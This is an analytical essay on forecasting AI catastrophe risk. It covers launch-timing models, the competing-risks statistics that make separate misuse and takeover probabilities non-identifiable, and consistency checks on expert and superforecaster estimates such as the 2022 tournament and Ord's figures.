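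A timing model that Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021) generalizes this result. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the hazard from everything else. If that hazard is 1.5% a year, far above the estimates in the student report, launching immediately gives a 50% chance of avoiding every catastrophe. Waiting about 17 years raises the chance to 52%, but waiting the full 50 years until AI is safe lowers it to 47%.

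The rule gives the best launch date for humanity, but it's possible that no developer will follow it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish developers who value their own survival can be expected to accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 50% to 20% might persuade a developer to launch immediately instead of waiting for the risk to fall to 5%.

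Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing considers how long people alive today can expect to live. If superintelligence raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Someone could accept this calculation and still believe that waiting would make catastrophe less likely. In an online version of the paper, Bostrom notes that he had planned to analyze which timing would minimize existential risk but left this for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

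## What the record cannot show about dependent risks

With hazards of 1% a year for misuse and 2% a year for takeover, misuse causes the first terminal catastrophe within 20 years in 15.0% of worlds. If the routes are independent, the standalone probability of misuse is 18.1%, but they probably aren't independent.

Even a record of millions of worlds, listing when each had its first terminal catastrophe and which route caused it, could not show whether the routes were dependent. A model with independent routes would fit that record exactly, whatever the true relation was. The statistician David Cox pointed out this problem for two risks in 1959, as Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012) recount in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*. Tsiatis (1975) proved the result for any number of risks in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing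 Risks*.

### The worlds that takeover ends first

Out of 1,000 worlds, about 150 have a misuse catastrophe first, 301 have a takeover first, and 549 have neither during the 20 years. The standalone probability of misuse depends on what would have happened in the 301 takeover worlds if takeover had been impossible, which nobody can observe.

The same record is consistent with different standalone probabilities of a misuse catastrophe within the 20 years, depending on how the routes are related. If the routes are independent, 31 of the 301 takeover worlds would otherwise have had a misuse catastrophe, which brings the total to 181 and the probability to 18.1%. If the routes exclude each other completely, none of the 301 would have had one, and the probability is 15.0%. If takeovers happen mostly in reckless worlds that were also close to a misuse catastrophe, perhaps 150 would have had one,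 and the probability is 30%.

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, because even unlimited data of the available kind could not determine it. Watching more worlds would make the 150 and the 301 more precise but would not help determine the 31.

### The Cox-Tsiatis theorem

Tsiatis starts from latent failure times. Each individual has one for each risk, and it is the age at which that risk would kill the individual if nothing else could. Only the earliest one shows up in the record. For AI, let *Y*<sub>M</sub> be the time at which misuse would end in catastrophe and *Y*<sub>T</sub> the time at which takeover would. Their joint survival function is

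J(*a*, *b*) = P(*Y*<sub>M</sub> > *a* and *Y*<sub>T</sub> > *b*)

Setting *b* to zero gives J(*t*, 0), the chance of avoiding a misuse catastrophe until time *t* if misuse were the only route. Setting both arguments to *t* gives J(*t*, *t*), the chance S(*t*) that neither catastrophe has happened by time *t*.

Tsiatis's first theorem connects this function to the record. Misuse causes the first catastrophe just after time *t* if *Y*<sub>M</sub> falls in that short interval and *Y*<sub>T</sub> is later. The rate at which this happens, *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*), is therefore the rate at which J falls as *a* increases past *t* while *b* stays at *t*:

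*f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) = −∂J/∂*a*, evaluated at *a* = *b* = *t*

The rate for takeover, *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*), comes from increasing *b* instead. If we picture J as the height of a hillside over a square map, the record gives the height and slopes along the diagonal, where *a* equals *b*. The standalone probabilities lie along two edges of the map, and many hillsides with the same height and slopes along the diagonal have different heights along those edges.

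The second theorem constructs a hillside with independent risks that matches any given diagonal. It takes three steps:

1. Divide each rate by the share of worlds still at risk to get the recorded hazards, *h*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) = *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*)/S(*t*) and *h*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) = *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*)/S(*t*).
2. Invent two new latent times that are independent of each other and have these hazards. With *H*<sub>M</sub> and *H*<sub>T</sub> as the cumulative hazards, their survival probabilities are *e*<sup>−*H*<sub>M</sub>(*t*)</sup> and *e*<sup>−*H*<sub>T</sub>(*t*)</sup>.
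3. Compare the records. In the new model, the chance that neither catastrophe has happened is the product of the two, *e*<sup>−(*H*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) + *H*<sub>T</sub>(*t*))</sup>. This equals S(*t*), because the real worlds drop out at the combined hazard *h*<sub>M</sub> + *h*<sub>T</sub>. Misuse then comes first at the rate *h*<sub>M</sub>(*t*)S(*t*), which is *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) again.

The construction works regardless of how the original latent times were related. Tsiatis noted that researchers often assumed independence and were satisfied when their model reproduced the recorded deaths. This agreement is not evidence for independence, because it would have appeared even if the times were dependent.

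Crowder showed in 1991 that even someone who knew both standalone distributions as well as the record could not work out the full joint distribution. He called this the "identifiability crisis".

### Tsiatis's example, and a mistake in it

To show how far wrong an analyst could go, Tsiatis used the joint survival function

J(*a*, *b*) = exp(−0.1*a* − 0.2*b* − *δab*)

where *δ* sets the strength of the dependence. Setting *b* to zero removes *δ*, so the true standalone survival for the first cause is *e*<sup>−0.1*a*</sup>, or 67% at time 4. The recorded hazard of the first cause, however, is 0.1 + *δt*. An analyst who assumes independence adds this up over time and gets a survival probability of exp(−0.1*t* − *δt*²/2).

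With *δ* = 0.02, the analyst calculates 57% at time 4. At time 10 she calculates 14%, but the true figure is 37%. In this population, individuals who would die late from one cause tend to die early from the other. Those who have escaped the second cause are therefore unusually prone to the first, and she treats their hazard as the whole population's.

Tsiatis also drew the curves for *δ* = 0.1. The analyst then calculates 30% at time 4 instead of 67%. This error is much more striking, but no population could have this survival function. The chance that both latent times fall within the first unit of time would be 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup> − *e*<sup>−0.2</sup> + *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about −5%. The function describes real probabilities only if *δ* is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The theorem doesn't depend on the example, but an illustration should use the smaller value.

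### Peterson's bounds

The record does put limits on the standalone probability. Arthur Peterson published these limits in 1976, and they can be worked out from the 1,000 worlds. Of the 301 worlds that takeover ended, anywhere from none to all could otherwise have had a misuse catastrophe in the period. The standalone probability of misuse therefore lies between its first-cause probability, 15.0%, and the total risk, 45.1%. For takeover, the range is 30.1% to 45.1%.

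The impossible version of Tsiatis's example violates the lower bound. By time 4, about 38% of individuals would have died of the first cause, even though only 33% would have died of it if it were the only cause.

*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) gives a small data set for a machine part. Five parts failed, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8. Five others were removed for other reasons, at times 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5, three of the ten had failed and four had been removed, so the chance that a part would fail by then if nothing else could remove it is between 30% and 70%. The Kaplan-Meier method, which assumes that failure and removal are independent, gives 47.5%.

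The bounds also require the standalone probability to rise in any period by at least the first-cause probability for that period, since those catastrophes really happened. In the main example, misuse causes the first catastrophe in 6.4% of worlds during the second decade. If its standalone probability were 25% after ten years, it would have to be at least 31.4% after twenty.

Peterson's bounds are wide when the competing risk is large. For takeover and misuse, they would be narrow if one route were very unlikely, but then the dependence between the two would hardly matter.

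### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Assuming something about the shape of the standalone hazard can narrow the range. Bedford and Meilijson consider a machine with constant recorded hazards and assume that the standalone hazard of each fault is constant too. For misuse in the main example, the standalone hazard must then be at least 1% a year and less than 3%. The lower limit is 1% because at the very start no world has been lost to takeover, so all the misuse is visible. The standalone probability over 20 years is then between 18.1% and 45.1%. Assuming independence gives the lowest figure, and Bedford and Meilijson warn engineers that it can make a part look much more reliable than it is.

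That warning depends on assuming a constant hazard. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, show that the error can be in either direction. They divide a population into five equal groups with different death rates. When true survival is 40%, the Kaplan-Meier method estimates 48% if the groups most likely to die are also the most likely to leave the study early, and 32% if they are the least likely to. A cause that makes both routes more dangerous in the same worlds resembles the first case, and exclusion resembles the second.

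Slud and Rubinstein also describe the dependence with a single number, *ρ*. Suppose takeover has ended one world and another is still at risk. If the takeover had not stopped misuse in the first world, its misuse hazard would now be *ρ* times that in the second. The usual independence estimate corresponds to *ρ* = 1, and Peterson's bounds to zero and infinity. The hazards in the main example give the following standalone probabilities over 20 years:

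| *ρ* | Misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| ½ | 16.6% | 31.6% |
| 1 (as under independence) | 18.1% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 27.0% | 39.2% |
| Infinite | 45.1% | 45.1% |

Assuming that *ρ* is between a half and two narrows the range for misuse from 30 points to about 4. Slud and Rubinstein applied the same assumption to data on 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lung. Peterson's bounds put the chance of going 51 months without a fatal heart attack, if the other two causes had been absent, between 17% and 43%. The assumption narrowed that range to between 26% and 36%.

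Many statisticians use a copula instead, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one without changing either. If they assume a particular copula, including the strength of the dependence, the record determines both standalone distributions. Schwarz and colleagues consider this as unrealistic as assuming independence. They show that someone who already knew the standalone distributions could work out the strength of the dependence within many common families of copulas. She could not do so if she allowed every symmetric copula, so choosing a family supplies information that the record lacks.

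### Covariates and exclusion restrictions

Covariates are recorded characteristics, such as age or blood pressure, that change the risks. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by James Heckman and Bo Honoré, gives conditions under which the theorem no longer applies to data with covariates. *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a set of notes on the paper, goes through the proof. Roughly, the covariates must vary enough that some people face almost no risk from one cause. Their deaths reveal the standalone distribution for the other cause, and the model then extends the result to everybody else.

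The conditions are hard to meet. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), in a draft of *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, point out that death certificates record only categories such as race, sex and marital status, which cannot vary in this way. They asked whether the United States had made progress against cancer since President Nixon declared war on it in 1971. Age-adjusted cancer mortality in 2000 was about the same as in the early 1970s, while mortality from heart disease had fallen a great deal. Smoking and obesity contribute to both, so better heart care may have kept alive people who were unusually likely to get cancer.

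Peterson's bounds alone could not show whether cancer survival had improved. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) then added weak assumptions about how the latent times change, for example that a new condition multiplies all of them for a given disease by the same factor. They did not assume that the diseases were independent. Their published bounds are fairly tight and suggest much larger improvements in cancer than earlier estimates did. Progress against AI misuse could be similarly hard to see. If safety researchers prevented takeovers in reckless worlds, misuse catastrophes might become more common even as safeguards against misuse improved.

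Another approach uses exclusion restrictions, which have nothing to do with exclusion between routes. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some covariate affects one risk and has no effect on the other. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, need one such covariate for each risk, and they also assume a family of copulas. For the Clayton family, the strength of the dependence is

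*θ* = *π* × *π*<sub>12</sub> / (*π*<sub>1</sub> × *π*<sub>2</sub>) − 1

Here *π* is the chance that neither event has happened, *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub> are its rates of change with respect to each covariate, and *π*<sub>12</sub> is the rate at which one covariate's effect on *π* changes with the other. If the risks are independent, the fraction equals 1 and *θ* is zero. In simulations, the method worked with a small bias on data sets of 100,000 observations, but smaller data sets gave very noisy or biased results.

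Screening orders for synthetic DNA could affect the risk of AI takeover as well as misuse, because a misaligned system might also order DNA. Better monitoring of AI agents could affect both risks too, since it could expose people who misuse the agents. Even if each measure affected only one risk, estimating how the risks depend on each other would require data from many worlds, and we have only one.

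Most work from 2026 has tried to identify less. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, drop the assumption about the copula but keep an exclusion restriction, which lets them identify only the ratio of two covariates' effects on a risk. A researcher could learn that one safeguard has twice the effect of another without learning the size of either effect. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) considers shocks that can cause both events at once, and finds that recording these ties separately gives some extra information about the dependence.

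*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) uses bounds instead of assuming independence when judging how well a model predicts survival. It tests these bounds on simulated data with 15 combinations of dependence and censoring. Simulation suits this test because the researchers set the dependence themselves and know the right answer.

The record can sometimes refute an assumption. Bedford and Meilijson's statistical test rejects some constant hazards as incompatible with the data. But when two assumptions both fit the record, it cannot show which is correct, and the theorem guarantees that independence always fits. Shih and colleagues conclude that any restriction strong enough to give more informative results cannot be tested. Support for such a restriction has to come from outside the record, for example from knowledge of how the two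 diseases develop.

### What it would mean to remove a route

Some statisticians reject latent failure times altogether. In 1978, Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and three co-authors argued that these times lack a physical interpretation. They wrote that the question of how often people would die of heart disease if cancer did not exist is not well posed until someone specifies how cancer would be removed. A drug that cured cancer might damage the heart, whereas persuading people to stop smoking would help it.

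Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, agree that data from a population exposed to every cause cannot show what would happen without one of them. They recommend working with the recorded hazards, which describe the actual population, and calculating what would follow if one of those hazards changed, for instance if deaths from heart disease between the ages of 40 and 60 halved.

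The objection applies strongly to AI. "The chance of takeover if misuse were impossible" could refer to a world where governments lock the best models inside a few secret laboratories, one where every model refuses dangerous requests, or one where nobody wants to kill or dominate anyone. Secrecy might make takeover more likely by keeping outside researchers from finding faults. Without malicious people, there might be less reason to race. The standalone probability of takeover is different in each world, and an expert who gives one number has probably not decided which world it applies to.

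The theorem is still relevant despite the objection. Latent times are one way to make "if it were the only route" precise, and the theorem shows that even this simplified version of the question can't be answered from the record. A forecaster who describes how misuse would become impossible has a clearer question, but she still needs evidence about what would happen in that case.

### Disasters that people survive

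When one catastrophe preempts the others, no one can observe whether they would have happened. Evidence about forestalling is easier to get, because people can in principle observe whether a takeover follows a survivable disaster. The disaster and the takeover are semi-competing risks, since only the takeover can preempt the other. *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) notes that data on semi-competing risks, unlike ordinary competing-risks data, contain at least partial information about how the two events are related.

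*An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 929 people with colon cancer. Of the 468 whose cancer came back, 414 died during the study, compared with 38 of the other 461. This comparison was possible only because the trial kept following patients after their cancer returned.

The usual tool is the illness-death model, which has the same form as the earlier three-state model of AI disasters. A healthy person can die directly or become ill first. Xu, Kalbfleisch and Tai (2010), in *Statistical Analysis of Illness–Death Processes and Semicompeting Risks Data*, compare the hazard of death after illness with the hazard at the same time without it. A ratio of 1 between the two means that illness does not change the hazard. In the earlier model, a disaster that halved the takeover hazard had a ratio of one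 half. The hazard can also depend on the time since the illness began, so the model could represent a political response that fades.

Xu and colleagues prefer this model partly because it assigns no probability to an illness that starts after death. Models with latent times do assign one, which researchers then have to interpret. For AI, the corresponding event would be a terrorist attack in a world where AI systems already prevent people from acting.

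A ratio can mislead if some worlds are more dangerous than others in ways nobody recorded. Suppose half of all worlds are safe, and the other half have a 10% annual hazard of a survivable disaster and a 4% hazard of takeover. The averages are 5% and 2%, as in the earlier model. Suppose also that each disaster halves the takeover hazard in its world, from 4% to 2%. Worlds without a disaster also have an average takeover hazard of 2% at the start, because half of them are safe. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that disasters make no difference to the takeover hazard.

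Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty. Xu and colleagues include frailty in their model, so that both it and the illness can account for the relation between the two events. Separating their effects requires further assumptions, such as a particular distribution for the frailty. Nevo and Gorfine (2020), in *Causal inference for semi-competing risks data*, discuss a related problem. Some people would become ill under one treatment but not another, so comparing deaths after illness between treatments compares different kinds of people. Nevo and Gorfine derive bounds on the effects and suggest a sensitivity analysis. Similarly, if a safety rule prevented the milder AI disasters, only the worse ones would remain, and the worlds that still had disasters would look more dangerous under the rule.

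### One history and no terminal catastrophe

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows exactly how often each route causes the first catastrophe. Nobody knows even this for AI, because there is only one history and it contains no terminal catastrophe by any route. The 15.0% and 30.1% in the main example come from invented hazards.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the total hazard. If the combined hazard had been 3% a year, the chance of getting through four years would have been 89%. At 20% a year, it would have been 45%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower hazard by only about two to one. They provide no information about how the total divides between misuse and takeover, or how the two risks depend on each other. Past hazards may also be a poor guide to later ones, because AI systems are becoming more capable. And if a route leads to extinction,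 no one will be left to record it.

Forestalling is observable in principle, but a single history would contain at most a few survivable disasters. After such a disaster, people could see whether governments restricted development and whether other countries followed, but not whether the takeover hazard had fallen. If it fell from 2% to 1% a year, for example, a year without a takeover would be likely at either rate. It would take about 70 such years for the evidence to favor the lower rate by two to one.

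Smaller incidents are more common, and researchers could follow individual companies instead of whole worlds. For example, they could check whether a company that has had a serious incident has fewer in the next two years than a similar company that hasn't. This would be semi-competing data of a sort, with the same problem of frailty, because companies that have incidents may be the careless ones. Even if companies do fix their own products after incidents, it would take a further argument to show that rival governments would agree on a halt.

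A forecaster therefore has judgments about each route but no record that could show how to combine them. She can still calculate how much the way she combines them matters.

### Reporting a total

If her numbers are first-cause probabilities, she can add them, and the dependence between the routes doesn't change the total. If they are standalone probabilities, she should say how she imagines the other route being absent.

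Suppose a forecaster puts the standalone probability of catastrophe at 18.1% for misuse and 33.0% for takeover. If removing one route would leave the other's latent time unchanged, the total probability of catastrophe from these routes lies between 33.0% (the larger of the two) and 51.1% (their sum). These limits leave out any effect of one route forestalling or worsening the other, so she has to account for those effects separately.

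To get a narrower range, she needs a measure of dependence that she can explain. Kendall's *τ* is one. Take two worlds at random, and ask whether the one where misuse would come earlier is also the one where takeover would come earlier. *τ* is the chance that the answer is yes minus the chance that it is no, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent routes. In the Clayton family, *θ* = 2*τ*/(1 − *τ*), and the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is

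(S<sub>M</sub><sup>−*θ*</sup> + S<sub>T</sub><sup>−*θ*</sup> − 1)<sup>−1/*θ*</sup>

where S<sub>M</sub> and S<sub>T</sub> are the standalone chances of avoiding each. With *τ* at 0.5, *θ* is 2 and the total risk is 39.3%. With *τ* at −0.5 it is 48.7%.

For AI, *τ* could plausibly be positive or negative. Continued progress and racing affect both routes, which pushes *τ* up, while exclusion pushes it down. An analyst who uses a range from −0.5 to 0.5 should say that it is a judgment that no data support.

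She can then repeat the calculation for different responses to a survivable disaster. The earlier three-state model gave a takeover risk of 27.7% if disasters halve the later hazard, 33.0% if they leave it unchanged and 41.6% if they double it. Combining each with the 18.1% for misuse gives these totals:

| Takeover hazard after a disaster | *τ* = 0.5 | *τ* = 0 | *τ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 35.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% |
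| Unchanged | 39.3% | 45.1% | 48.7% |
| Doubled | 45.9% | 52.1% | 56.5% |

The response to disasters matters slightly more here than the dependence does. With independent routes, the total varies by 11 points between the top and bottom rows, compared with 9 points across the middle row. The choice of copula also matters, since the Gumbel family, which concentrates the dependence differently, gives 36.1% instead of 39.3% when *τ* is 0.5 and disasters change nothing.

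A fair report of these results would give a total of about 45% if the routes are independent and disasters don't change the hazard, and a range from about 36% to 57% under the table's other assumptions. It should include the table, so that readers who are confident that disasters would lead to a halt can use the top row. The range is not a confidence interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the assumptions. It was also calculated with the 18.1% and the hazards behind the takeover figures held fixed, and a forecaster who doubts those values should vary them as well.

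## Checking expert estimates for consistency

Estimates can contradict one another even when nobody knows which of them is wrong. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of takeover by 2050 and a 15% chance of any AI catastrophe by then, she has to change at least one number. Four checks catch most mistakes of this sort:

1. All the estimates use the same endpoint, period and background assumptions.
2. The total is at least as large as the largest route.
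3. The total is no larger than the sum of the routes' occurrence probabilities plus the chance of a catastrophe from any other cause.
4. Conditional estimates multiply back to the totals. If she gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance of takeover by then if it arrives, her overall chance of takeover must be at least 10%.

The order of the checks matters because comparing estimates for different endpoints or periods proves nothing. The second and third checks apply the earlier bounds on a total, so they work for occurrence and first-cause probabilities but not for standalone probabilities. Passing all four checks shows only that the estimates could all be true together, and a forecaster who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero would also pass.

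### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a good test because participants forecast the total risk of a global catastrophe as well as the risk from particular causes, with AI as one cause among several. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, which can't be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were as follows:

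| Cause | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Both totals exceed the risk from the largest cause, so they pass the second check. They pass the third only if causes missing from the list contribute at least 1.07 points to the risk of catastrophe and 0.53 points to the risk of extinction. The catastrophe figure is easy to believe, since a conventional world war or a famine could kill a tenth of humanity. The extinction figure is harder to believe, because the missing causes would have to be more likely than AI to end humanity, and about seven times as likely as nuclear weapons.

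The gap is wider for extinction by 2050. The median total was 0.3%, while the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to 0.04%. Nobody forecast the risk from pathogens by 2050, but the forecast for 2100 was only about 0.01%, so including it would still leave more than four fifths of the total without a listed cause.

The pathogen figures are less comparable than the others because they come from separate surveys, with no debate or written reasons. The organizers kept these questions out of the main tournament because the institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pandemics could spread dangerous ideas. The last survey was completed by 73 superforecasters. The difference in method probably matters little here, since few participants changed their minds about the questions they did debate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing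 "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the estimated risk from pathogens would have to be more than 40 times as high to close the extinction gap.

Williams noticed another sign that people may not connect their overall estimates with specific causes. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to large death tolls from pathogens, especially engineered ones, yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and biological weapons. One or both groups may have treated death tolls and their causes as unrelated questions, or the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

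### Medians that do not add up

Even if every superforecaster was perfectly consistent, the medians could still disagree. Suppose three forecasters each believe that two routes cannot both happen, so each adds the two to get a total:

| Forecaster | Route A | Route B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Second | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Third | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 11% |

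The medians for the routes add up to 10%, but the median total is 11%. If the same numbers were paired as 1 + 5, 5 + 1 and 10 + 10, the median total would be 6%. The median total can therefore be higher or lower than the sum of the medians, and the difference can be large. If each of three people gives a different route a 10% chance and the other two routes 0%, the median for every route is zero and the median total is 10%.

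The problem disappears if every forecaster has the same rank on every question, because every median then comes from the same person. Participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This tendency should have reduced the gap without removing it.

If each person's estimates add up to their total, the means do too. Grilo (2024) converted the participants' extinction forecasts into annual risks in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* and calculated medians and means for superforecasters and experts together. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to about 50% of the median total, while the means for the same causes add up to about 90% of the mean total. So most of the extinction gap seems to come from using medians, and pathogens and unlisted causes could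 easily account for the remaining 10%.

One person's answer can dominate a mean. The highest forecast for natural causes was 0.885% a year, equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, and it accounts for about 70% of the mean for that category. Grilo also left out answers of exactly zero, which five people gave for the total and ten gave for nuclear weapons, but including them changes the 90% figure by only about one percentage point.

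Pooling can also hide a split between two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. If the camps were equal in size, the pooled median would fall somewhere between these figures, at a value that perhaps nobody believes. Adding one person to either camp would move the median into that camp's range of estimates.

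The second check still works with medians. If everyone's total is at least as large as their estimate for one route, the median total is at least as large as the median for that route. Using medians therefore can't explain a violation, provided the same people, or similar ones, answered both questions.

We can't check even this much with the experts' numbers from the tournament. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3% for AI, nuclear experts 0.55% for nuclear weapons, and seven biorisk experts about 1% for pathogens. These add up to roughly 4.6%, but different people supplied each part, so we can't use the difference from 6% to judge anyone's consistency.

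### Conditional forecasts from the tournament

In the survey after the tournament, the organizers asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar compares this with the group's median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts.

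But the question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction from any cause. The matching forecast is therefore the one for total extinction risk, and the superforecasters' median for that in the tournament was also 1%. Taken literally, the answers imply that AGI makes no difference to the risk of extinction.

Many respondents probably assumed that the question was about AI. In that case, by the fourth check, if AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% risk of extinction by AI and the overall risk is 0.225%, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. A superforecaster who gave those two answers and also expected AGI by 2070 would have contradicted herself.

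### Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the best-known table of existential risk estimates, covering the following hundred years. He gives 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. His estimate is 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and the same for all other natural risks combined.

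These add up to 19.0%, while Ord's total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. First-cause probabilities should add up exactly to the total, but if these are standalone probabilities of independent risks, they combine to 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord also warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimates are therefore consistent at the precision he claims for them, and the gap of 2.3 points is not evidence that he thinks one risk protects against another.

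Readers who know the table only from summaries could draw the opposite conclusion, that Ord's total is too high. Hadshar lists his figures only for the causes that the tournament covered (AI, engineered and natural pathogens, nuclear war and other natural risks), and these add up to only 13.4%. The list omits several rows, chiefly the unforeseen and other human-caused risks, which contribute 5.3 points.

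### Why the description of a risk changes its estimate

Psychologists have found that people often give a higher probability to a set of specific possibilities than to the general category that contains them. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence. The judged probability of A rather than B is

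P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Unpacking a description into its parts can only leave its support the same or increase it, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, for a probability of 10%. If "a catastrophe through misuse, takeover or an accident" has a support of 2, the probability rises to 18%, although the event is the same.

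An inconsistency between estimates does not show which one is less accurate. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford undergraduates estimated on average that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths in the United States. Others, who judged the parts separately, gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so in this case the estimate for the general category was worse.

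This finding makes it harder to infer protection from a total that is smaller than the sum of its parts. Statisticians assign each death to one cause, so overlap cannot explain why 73% exceeds 58%. If a forecaster gives 10% for misuse, 20% for takeover and 20% for either, she may believe that every misuse catastrophe would end in a takeover, or she may just have thought harder about each route than about the total.

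The superforecasters' estimates of total risk were larger than the sum of their estimates for individual causes, the reverse of what support theory predicts. This doesn't refute the theory, because unlisted causes and the use of medians could both have raised the totals relative to the sums. The participants also had months to compare their answers.

People also forget what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees for a car that fails to start. One group saw a tree with six named branches, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Another group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group assigned 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so the second group should have assigned 46.8% to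 "all other problems", but they assigned only 14.0%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

A forecaster who considers only misuse and takeover will probably assign too little probability to all other routes, even if the form has a box for them. Misuse and takeover then appear to cover more of the total risk than they do.

### Wording effects among AI researchers

Estimates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues clearly fail the second check. The survey randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question about AI risk. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 660 others estimated the chance that human inability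 to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%.

The second question covers only one route to the outcome in the first, so its answer should not be higher. Chance is unlikely to explain why it was, since the difference between the means is about three times its standard error, assuming both groups' answers were equally spread out. The mention of losing control probably reminded people of a way things could go wrong. A third wording added a 100-year deadline. Its median was again 5% and its mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%, so these answers were consistent with those to the first question.

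The answer scale can affect estimates far more than the wording of the question. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. One reader of the announcement suggested that percentages anchor people to numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, most of whom had already thought about the question, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody in the exchange knew how much smaller.

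### Route-level estimates from 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. If nobody took new precautions, the experts estimated, the probability of catastrophe would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

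The third check is useless here. The 24 figures add up to at least 250%, and if the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be more than 90%. The panel's figures are consistent with any value of that probability from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are likely correlated.

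The categories also overlap. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under weapons too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralization to include increased inequality, which is also part of a separate risk. It also lists competition between developers as a risk, although competition is better described as something that makes other catastrophes more likely. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

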